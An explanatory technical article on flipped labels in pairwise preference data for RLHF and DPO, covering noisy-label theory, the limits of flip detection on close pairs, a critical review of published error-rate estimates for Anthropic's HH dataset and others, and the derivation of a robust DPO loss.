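# Detecting Flipped Labels in Pairwise Preference Data: What Noisy-Label Learning Theory Shows

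## Preference pairs, flipped labels and hard pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Developers train language models on large numbers of these pairs so that the models learn to write the kind of answer people choose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the labels are wrong because the dataset records the response the annotator did not mean to choose. Researchers have studied wrong labels in training data for decades, mostly in tasks such as sorting photographs into categories, and several groups have since applied the theory to preference pairs. Preference pairs add a difficulty that seldom arises with photographs, which is that people sincerely disagree about which of two answers is better. In the data, a sincere minority vote looks exactly like a mistake.

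### Collecting pairs and training on them

The modern set-up predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. Contractors could also call the clips equally good. If a contractor declined to compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores.

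For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common procedure. A model that has already had some fine-tuning generates two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller picks one. The pick is stored as the chosen response and the other as the rejected one. Pairs now also come from public websites. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses 155,577 human-labelled pairs from Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two models. The researchers kept only single-turn conversations and dropped ties. They also obtained 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity, which shows that some recorded votes do not express anyone's opinion of the answers.

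Learning from the labels requires some model of how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B. The reward r(A) is a number that scores how well A answers the prompt, and the logistic function σ turns a difference in rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a difference of 0.4 gives about 0.6, and a difference of 2.9 gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change p, because p depends only on their difference. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

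To fit a reward model, one minimises the loss

L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ].

In this expression, x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, r_φ a neural network with adjustable parameters φ, and E the average over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Each pair contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so the loss falls as the model rewards chosen responses more highly than rejected ones. A second stage then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point.

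Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, folds the two stages into one. They showed that the language model which solves the second stage already contains the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of every comparison. Substituting that expression into the loss gives

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ].

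The language model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns probability π_θ(y|x) to response y given prompt x. The reference model π_ref is the frozen starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to it. The quantity β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] serves as the reward.

This loss weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), which is large when the model currently ranks the two responses against the label. Rafailov and colleagues intended this, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model gets wrong. But it also means that once a model has learned the correct preference for a pair, a reversed label gets more weight than a correct one. If the model favours the better response by a margin of 3, a correct label has a weight of about 0.05 and a reversed label about 0.95, twenty times as much.

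### Two things people call a wrong label

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) separate annotation error from what they call human label variation. Errors have invalid causes, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or an interface fault. Variation is legitimate disagreement that better annotator training would not remove. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly separates lapses of attention and unclear guidelines from differences in personal belief and experience.

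A flipped label records the opposite of the annotator's actual judgement because of an error. A minority label correctly records a sincere preference for the response that most annotators would not choose. The clean preference probability, p, is the probability that an annotator who makes no slip of attention or recording prefers a given response. When p is 0.6 for response A, 40% of these annotators choose B. A dataset of a thousand such pairs with one label each will contain about 400 minority labels, even if no labels are flipped.

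Annotators often disagree about which response in a pair is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets where several people had judged every pair. Leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found annotators on opposite sides in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In one case, annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word response better answered a prompt asking if a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements that the researchers classified by hand and in 44% of those from HelpSteer2. They report that more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

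The "errors" category in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy covers hallucinations and other faults in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. It does not count annotators' own mistakes, so Xu, Santosh and Plank read too much into the study when they cite it as showing that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The study is good evidence that most disagreement is sincere, but weak evidence about how often labels flip.

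An annotator can sincerely prefer the wrong answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among its common sources of preference error that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators prefer fluent wrong answers. If an annotator believes a fluent falsehood and records the preference they hold, the label is not flipped. A method that perfectly restored p would therefore restore the bias too.

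Some annotators may also have no opinion about a pair, in which case there is no good answer to whether their label is flipped. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue from sixty years of behavioural research that people often answer without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot from available cues. In the RLHF data they examined, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

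Ties are a milder version of the same problem. If neither response is better and the annotator must choose one, the label is random, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as p = 0.5. The model gives the same value to a pair on which half the public firmly prefers one response and half firmly prefers the other. Xu, Santosh and Plank rightly distinguish shared indifference from polarised disagreement, but single forced-choice labels cannot show which is present. Both kinds of pair are hard pairs, meaning pairs with p near 0.5.

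### Models of the noise

The theory of noisy labels describes errors with a noise transition matrix, a table giving the probability that each true label ends up as each recorded one. For a preference pair it has two rows and two columns:

| Annotator's judgement | Recorded as "A better" | Recorded as "B better" |
|---|---|---|
| A better | 1 − ε_A | ε_A |
| B better | ε_B | 1 − ε_B |

Each row adds up to one. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, work with class-conditional noise, in which these entries depend only on the example's true label. That is a reasonable approximation for images, where annotators are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. In a preference pair, though, the two classes are often just the responses' positions on a screen. The rates ε_A and ε_B would differ if, say, tired annotators tended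 to click on the left. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use the fact that swapping the two responses reverses the label. Image classes such as leopard and jaguar don't have this symmetry. If the two rates are equal, a single flip rate, ε, describes the noise.

Noise is instance-dependent if its rate varies with the content of the example. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, expect human annotators to make more errors on intrinsically harder examples. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the same point about preference data, saying that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Disagreement is a poor proxy for error, for the reasons above, but annotators plausibly make more mistakes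 on long, confusing pairs.

Papers in the classical theory also differ on what a true label is. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assume that every example has one hidden true label, so any departure from it is an error. Menon and colleagues allow clean labels to be uncertain and use "noise" only for an additional disturbance from outside. Preference pairs need this broader assumption, because under the narrower one all 400 minority labels in the example with p = 0.6 would count as errors.

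*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys 62 remedies for noisy labels. The ones that matter for preference pairs use loss correction, filtering or relabelling.

Loss correction keeps every label, without identifying which are wrong, and changes the training loss so that noisy labels lead to the same optimum as clean ones. In one version, Patrini and colleagues pass the model's predictions through the transition matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. They proved that the best model under this loss is also the best model for clean data, provided the matrix is known and invertible.

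Filtering and relabelling do require that decision. Filtering removes suspect pairs, and Song and colleagues warn that such cleaning tends to remove correctly labelled examples too. Relabelling keeps the suspect pairs but reverses their labels. Reversing the label of a sound pair does more harm than discarding the pair, because it adds an error to the data.

### What random flips do to a preference

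Contrary labels can arise at two stages. First the annotator forms a judgement, preferring A with probability p. Then, with probability ε, an error reverses it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses this sequence to simulate teachers. It draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry model, and a separate step may then flip it. Each step can be switched on alone, so one teacher is merely inconsistent on close calls, while another has firm preferences and misreports 10% of them. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this design, with all of the benchmark's imperfections active at once. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two stages to language models and attributes the second to distraction or malicious tampering.

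A recorded label for A can come about in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, or the annotator preferred B and an error reversed it. Adding the probabilities gives the observed preference probability:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Expanding this gives q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flips therefore shrink every preference towards indifference by the same factor. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 0.8, so p = 0.95 becomes q = 0.86, p = 0.6 becomes 0.58, and p = 0.5 does not change. As long as ε is below one half, the factor is positive and the more popular response remains the more popular one. Menon and colleagues proved a general result of this kind that holds even when the flip rate varies from example to example, provided it is below one half everywhere. With varying rates, each preference keeps its direction,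 but the ranking of pairs by preference strength may change. For example, a pair with p = 0.9 and 30% flips looks more evenly split than a pair with p = 0.7 and no flips.

Christiano and colleagues built a version of this into their reward model in 2017. They assumed that 10% of answers were uniformly random, because human error does not fall to zero as the choice becomes obvious. Half of all random answers match the annotator's judgement, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of ε = 0.05. Without such a term, the Bradley-Terry model can fit a mistake on an obvious pair only by reducing the pair's estimated reward difference. Flipped labels shrink large reward differences by a greater proportion than small ones. At ε = 0.1, a true difference of 2.9 shows up in the labels as 1.8, while a difference of 0.41 shows up as 0.32.

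Because flips preserve the direction of the preference, unlimited labels would be enough to identify the more popular response. With a finite number of labels, the shrinkage makes this harder. On a close pair, it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips, which is about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average margin fell to half its original size at 16% swapped labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one, and it did not change in step with accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. In the formula, q − ½ halves at 25%. The comparison is loose because margins are on a different scale from probabilities and the dataset already contained errors,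 but the formula does predict that margins will shrink without a matching drop in accuracy. At 50% the labels hold no information, but the trained model departed from the ideal because its scores still tended to follow the length of the response.

Someone who knows neither p nor ε cannot recover both from the labels of a single pair, however many labels it has. For example, the formula gives q = 0.58 for p = 0.6 with ε = 0.1, for p = 0.58 with no errors, and for p = 0.7 with ε = 0.3.

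### The best possible detector

Suppose all the same that someone does know both. Most annotators would prefer A, with probability p, and the label in the dataset favours B. Two histories could have produced it. The annotator may have preferred A and an error flipped the label, which has probability εp. Or the annotator may have belonged to the minority, with the label recorded faithfully, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label is flipped is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

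P(flipped) = εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

For a label that agrees with the majority, the same reasoning applies with p and 1 − p swapped. The table shows the results for a flip rate of 0.1, with counts for 1,000 labels at each level of p.

| p | Labels against the majority | Flipped labels among them | Chance that a contrary label is flipped | Chance that an agreeing label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
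| 0.95 | 140 | 95 | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 0.60 | 420 | 60 | 0.14 | 0.069 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At p = 0.95 a contrary label is more likely than not to be an error. At p = 0.6 it is six times as likely to be a sincere disagreement as an error. At p = 0.5 there is no majority to contradict, and the chance of a flip is 0.10 whichever response the label favours, the same as before seeing the label, so the label on such a hard pair carries no information about whether it was flipped. A better algorithm would not change this, because the calculation already assumes that p and ε are known exactly.

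A contrary label is more likely to be an error than a minority view only when p is above 1 − ε, so the rarer errors are, the more lopsided a pair has to be before reversing the label makes sense. The 1,000 labels at p = 0.6 contain 100 flips. Reversing all 420 contrary labels would repair 60 of the flips, miss the 40 that happen to agree with the majority, and corrupt 360 sincere votes, leaving 400 wrong labels instead of 100. At p = 1, which much of the classical theory assumes, every contrary label is an error and relabelling is safe.

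The Bradley-Terry model puts the result in a form closer to what practical detectors compute. The log-odds that a label is flipped equal

log(ε / (1 − ε)) + (reward of the rejected response − reward of the chosen response).

If the flip rate is constant, the ideal way to rank labels by how likely they are to be flipped is to sort them by how strongly the true rewards contradict them. A detector that sorts by a trained model's margin approximates this ranking. How closely it does so depends on how well the model learned the rewards from data that contain flipped labels.

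A common score for such rankings is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random unflipped one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among pairs with the same p, the ideal detector can only separate labels that go against the majority from labels that agree with it. A flipped label goes against the majority with probability p and an unflipped one with probability 1 − p. Counting equal scores as half, the AUROC is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p whatever the flip rate. On pairs with a 60–40 split, no detector that relies on the label and the rewards can exceed 0.6, so an experiment that reaches 0.9 on randomly flipped labels must have used much clearer pairs. If the flip rate varies with content, a detector could improve by learning which pairs are more likely to be flipped, but the label itself would still give it no information on a hard pair.

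Getting past this ceiling requires a different kind of information, such as a second answer from the same annotator. More votes from other people only improve the estimate of p. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did something similar for a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and explained their labels in writing, then judged in a second round whether each of the 1,933 label-explanation pairs made sense, including their own. For preference pairs, if an annotator holds a steady view and each recording of it has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, two matching answers cut the chance that the first was flipped from 0.10 to about 0.01, and two conflicting answers raise it to 0.50, even at p = 0.5. However, Ghafouri and colleagues give reason to doubt that annotators' views are steady. The major public datasets could not be checked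 this way in any case, because, according to Xu, Santosh and Plank, they hold one annotator's label for each pair or a single aggregate of several.

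## How many labels are wrong: the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness dataset

The public datasets hold one label per pair, so nobody can count their flipped labels directly. Published error figures come from comparing the labels with a second opinion from a person or a model. Several groups have done this for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, usually called HH. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports over 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it.

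*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers created the dataset by chatting with a language model and picking one of two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part (about 118,000 comparisons), they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part (about 44,000), they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the preferred response is the one they did not pick. A worker who forgot which task they were on would produce a flipped label.

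Other labels in HH that look wrong probably reflect what the crowdworkers really preferred. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Anthropic chose its regular workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's. It left out ties and the weakest preferences, which should have removed many pairs that were hard to judge.

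### Agreement between people

Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the test pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, but they suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward models were several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With 320 pairs, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although Anthropic had trained it to predict the crowdworkers' choices. This can happen because a model that learns from many people's labels averages out some of their individual mistakes and preferences.

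Two projects at OpenAI found higher agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained and monitored their labelers and dismissed the weakest. Excluding cases of indifference, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

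*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% agreement among a separate group who had not taken the project's screening test. The second group's higher agreement is surprising because the test selected labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers' judgements.

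### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose two annotators label the same pair independently. Each records a preference for response A with the observed preference probability q, so they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Substituting the earlier formula for q gives

agreement = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)²(2p − 1)².

An agreement rate cannot separate the flip rate ε from the clean preference probability p, because it depends on them only through the product (1 − 2ε)²(2p − 1)². Agreement of 75%, for example, has several possible explanations. If every pair has one true answer that all attentive annotators would give, then p = 1 and (1 − 2ε)² = 0.5, so ε is about 0.15. If annotators make no errors and p is the same for every pair, then (2p − 1)² = 0.5, so p is about 0.85. A flip rate of 0.05 with p = 0.89 also gives 75%, as does a dataset with no errors in which half the pairs have an obvious answer and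 half are ties.

For HH, the researchers and crowdworkers may have had different error rates, so the corresponding calculation gives a range of flip rates. If every pair has one true answer, 63% agreement implies a flip rate of about 0.25 when both groups err equally often, and a crowdworker flip rate of 0.37 when the researchers are never wrong. If the disagreements reflect different preferences instead, the flip rate could be zero. Quoting 37% as the share of wrong labels in HH therefore assumes that each pair has a right answer and that the researchers always knew it.

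Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labelers' answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If disagreement came only from a mixture of obvious pairs and ties, voting would not have helped, because a majority vote on a tie is still equally likely to go either way. But the result fits flipped labels and sincere minority labels equally well. Agreement would rise to 78% if labelers flipped 17% of labels on pairs with one true answer, and also if they made no errors but, on every pair, 83% of them sincerely preferred the same response (p = 0.83).

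The 95% agreement after discussion looks like better evidence that most disagreements are slips, since people can correct a slip once somebody points it out. But colleagues who discuss a comparison may also persuade each other.

### Reward models trained on the same labels

A reward model's scores can be used to check every label in the dataset. Bai and colleagues tested whether their models predicted held-out labels as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model implies from the two responses' scores. For models trained only on the helpfulness data, accuracy closely matched that prediction.

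This gives a rough upper limit on the share of flipped labels. If a share ε of the labels on clear pairs is flipped at random, no model can correctly predict more than 1 − ε of them. The predicted accuracy reaches 95% at a score difference of 3, so if the match still holds at that difference, at most about 5% of the labels on such pairs are flipped. The limit does not apply to hard pairs, where people may make mistakes more often.

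In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reward models to look for individual wrong labels. They trained ten on HH, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. The average was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, which means the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had been trained on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues describe these labels as possibly incorrect.

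The 25% figure is too high as an estimate of the flip rate unless nearly all the disagreement in HH is error. A perfect reward model would contradict minority labels as well as flipped ones. If p were 0.75 on every pair and nobody made mistakes, the model would still contradict 25% of the labels. Real models also misjudge some pairs, and they may memorise some flipped labels during training, which would hide those flips. UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, shows a similar disagreement rate. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs that the experiment treated as clean.

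Wang and colleagues then compared the ensemble with the language model GPT-4. They sorted the validation pairs by average margin, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them all. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the group with the highest margins, 54.4% of a group with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the group with the lowest. In one pair with a margin of almost exactly zero, the user began by asking for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for, so it is hard to say which is better.

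The agreement at the two ends shows that the ensemble and GPT-4 largely pick the same response as better, but not that the crowdworkers failed to record their own preferences. The 95.6% also can't be used to estimate how clean the labels on obvious pairs are. The margin is positive only when the models' ranking matches the label, so sorting by margin puts flipped labels on obvious pairs in the bottom group and leaves the top group unusually clean.

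#### Reversing the lowest-scoring labels

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues split the training data into ten equal parts by average margin and trained a reward model on each. Models trained on the two parts with the lowest margins did worse than chance on the validation set. Models trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining parts produced useful models, although the part with the highest margins did not produce the best one. When they reversed the labels in the lowest two parts and trained again, accuracy improved substantially. They take this as confirmation that the dataset contains noise.

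The experiment would have given much the same result with no flipped labels. In the earlier example, p = 0.75 for every pair and every annotator records their view faithfully. A good ensemble will give negative margins to the quarter of labels that reflect the minority view. A model trained on only those labels will learn the reverse of the majority's preferences and do worse than chance on ordinary pairs, and reversing the labels will fix this. The experiment therefore shows that the ensemble can find labels that go against the prevailing preference in HH. Whether those labels are errors depends on how lopsided annotators' preferences are. With 10% flips and p = 0.75, only a quarter of the contrary labels would be errors.

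Another result from Wang and colleagues is evidence against random flips as the main explanation. They trained reward models on the whole dataset, with and without correcting the suspect labels, and tested them on the original validation labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs where the two agree. The corrected models performed better overall, but the uncorrected ones did better on the original labels. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the noise.

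But a model cannot learn to predict which held-out labels were flipped at random. If a model matches a share a of the labels before each is flipped with probability ε, it will match ε + (1 − 2ε)a of them afterwards, so the model that is better on clean labels should also be better on noisy ones. If models trained on the uncorrected labels predict the original labels better, and by more than chance, they must have learned a pattern in the crowdworkers' choices that the corrections removed. That pattern could be a shared taste, a shared bias or a recurring kind of mistake.

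### A committee of outside reward models

Models trained on HH may absorb its errors, so *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark. For each pair, the researchers counted how many models preferred the response labeled as chosen in HH.

| Models agreeing with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
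|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The first two rows together give the study's headline finding that over 25% of the dataset has low or no agreement with the committee. The second row is weak evidence of error, because if eight models voted independently on two equally good responses, at most three would agree with the label 36% of the time, whatever the label was. The first row is more informative. All eight models favour the same response in about 44% of the pairs, and the human label contradicts them in 16% of those pairs.

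To find out why, Yeh and colleagues sampled 40 pairs from each of the four groups, half from each part of the dataset, and had three annotators label all 160. The annotators explained their choices and, unlike the original crowdworkers, could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. They agreed with the original label more often in the groups where more of the committee agreed with it. In the harmlessness part, they rated both responses bad in a large share of the pairs where the committee was split.

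The researchers then identified the cause of the unreliability in three kinds of cases. The first column below covers labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted. The second covers pairs where most annotators found both responses bad, and the third covers pairs where the annotators disagreed with each other.

| Source of unreliability | Contradicted by all eight models | Both responses bad | Annotators disagreed |
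|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses irrelevant or misinformed | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Of these sources, only mislabelling could involve flipped labels in the strict sense. The next three are sincere disagreement, and the last two produce near-ties. In one mislabelled example, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one proposed dancing, hiking and cooking together. The crowdworker might have misclicked, or might have read carelessly and sincerely picked the worse answer.

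The 64% comes from a small sample. The percentages in that column fit 33 cases, of which 21 were mislabelled. If 21 of the 40 sampled pairs in the first group contain a clear mistake, and that group makes up 7.11% of HH, such mistakes affect about 4% of the dataset. Yeh and colleagues later describe the 64% as the share of human mistakes that fall in this group, but their table doesn't support that because they did not count the mistakes outside it.

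About 4% is still the most useful estimate for HH, because people looked at the pairs and separated mistakes from matters of taste. It could be too low, since some of the committee will usually agree with a flipped label on a less obvious pair, or too high, since an annotator can sincerely prefer a bad answer.

### Why the 6% figure for safety data is not comparable

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a lower error rate for safety data, an average of 6.16% across eleven label sets. Most of these sets do not record preferences between two responses. Seven come from a single collection of online comments that people rated for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. The method assumes that texts with similar meanings have the same true label, and it flags a label that contradicts the labels of similar texts.

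The highest rate, 15.11%, is for the harmlessness part of HH. To get it, Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". As they point out, if both conversations are harmful, this creates a false label even when the original comparison was sound. Before cleaning, the two rows of their estimated noise transition matrix were nearly identical, with entries of about 50%, so the new labels carried almost no information about harm. The 15.11% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often crowdworkers picked the wrong response.

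The 6.16% figure also counts flagged labels, most of which nobody checked. For one label set, toxicity, in-house annotators reviewed 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 others. They judged 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the others to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that their algorithm detects 69% of errors, which is the flagged share of the errors found in this sample. But half of the sample was flagged, compared with fewer than 5% of the full set. If the sample's error rates hold for the full set, about 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong by the annotators' standard, and the algorithm catches about a tenth of them. That standard may differ from the original one, under which a comment counted as toxic if at least 30% of its raters thought so.

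### Asking the same annotator twice

Asking the same annotator twice can also help measure the flip rate. If the annotator's view stays the same and flips are independent, the two answers match with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)². This doesn't depend on the clean preference probability, because it no longer matters how many other people share the annotator's view. All four combinations below give 75% agreement between different people, but different rates of agreement when the same person answers twice.

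| Flip rate | Clean preference probability | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 75% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 75% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 75% | 100% |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between so that they don't just remember their first answer. They calculate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

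The method misses any error that occurs both times. An annotator who misreads the instructions, or who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else, will repeat the mistake and look reliable. A program that stores the two responses in the wrong order will reverse both answers.

Unsteady views cause the opposite problem, because people may change their answer without having recorded either answer wrongly. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored models' responses and sometimes saw the same exchange again. They examined 44 cases where one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 25 cases to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, and one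 to a genuine but unsettled view. The other four looked like failures of measurement, such as careless reading.

That classification rests on judgement, and erratic scores for a greeting could equally come from inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. If they are right, the rate at which people contradict themselves is only an upper limit on the rate of independent slips, and may be considerably higher than the true rate.

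Their experiment on removing inconsistent annotators used a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For each annotator, the researchers measured how much the ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this measure. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much.

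To test the effect on majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. So the choice of annotators can change the verdict when there are few of them, but these reversals, including the reported 18.6%, are not a count of mistakes. The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness, because annotators will look less consistent if they notice that two prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. The link between consistency and severity is still a reason not to assume that annotation errors cancel out.

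### The estimates compared

For HH, the evidence best supports clear mistakes in roughly 4% of the labels, with an unknown number of flips on harder pairs.

| Dataset | Method | Figure | What it can be taken to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Researchers relabelled about 320 pairs (Bai and colleagues) | 63% agreement | A flip rate anywhere from 0 to 0.37, depending on how much people sincerely differ |
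| HH | Ten reward models trained on HH (Wang and colleagues) | About 25% of pairs have a negative average margin | How many labels go against the learned preference, including minority labels and model errors |
| HH | Eight outside reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | All eight contradict 7.11% of labels; at least five contradict about 26% | The 7.11% is a good place to look for mistakes; the 26% includes many close calls |
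| HH | Three annotators reviewed a sample (Yeh and colleagues) | 64% of the cases examined in the 7.11% group were mislabelled | Clear mistakes in about 4% of HH, from a very small sample |
| Reddit summaries | Labelers compared with each other (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% agreement | A flip rate of at most about 0.17 if labelers err equally and independently |
| InstructGPT data | Labelers compared with each other | 72.6% and 77.3% agreement | At most about 0.16 and 0.13 on the same assumptions |
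| UltraFeedback | One independent reward model (*PLC-DPO*) | 22.9% disagreement | A reward model can contradict over a fifth of labels that researchers treat as clean |
| Eleven safety label sets | Comparison with the labels of similar texts (Zhu and colleagues) | 6.16% flagged on average | How many labels look out of place, mostly on single items; not a flip rate for pairs |
| PluriHarms | Removing the less consistent annotators (Ghafouri and colleagues) | 18.6% of majority verdicts reversed | Verdicts from small groups depend on who is in them; not an error rate |

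## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate: robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO) is a loss correction for preference pairs with a known flip rate. It adapts a 2013 result about ordinary two-class labels.

### An unbiased loss for two classes

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied binary classifiers trained on data in which some labels were flipped at known rates. They replaced the usual loss on each example with a weighted combination of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite label.

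The weights follow from a short calculation. Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B. Let L_A be the loss for the label "A better" and L_B the loss for "B better", and give the recorded label weight a and the opposite label weight b. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct and the combined loss is aL_A + bL_B. With probability ε the record is flipped and the combined loss is aL_B + bL_A. The average is

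[(1 − ε)a + εb] L_A + [εa + (1 − ε)b] L_B.

This equals the clean loss L_A if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, which requires

a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label −0.33. The first bracket is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the second is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

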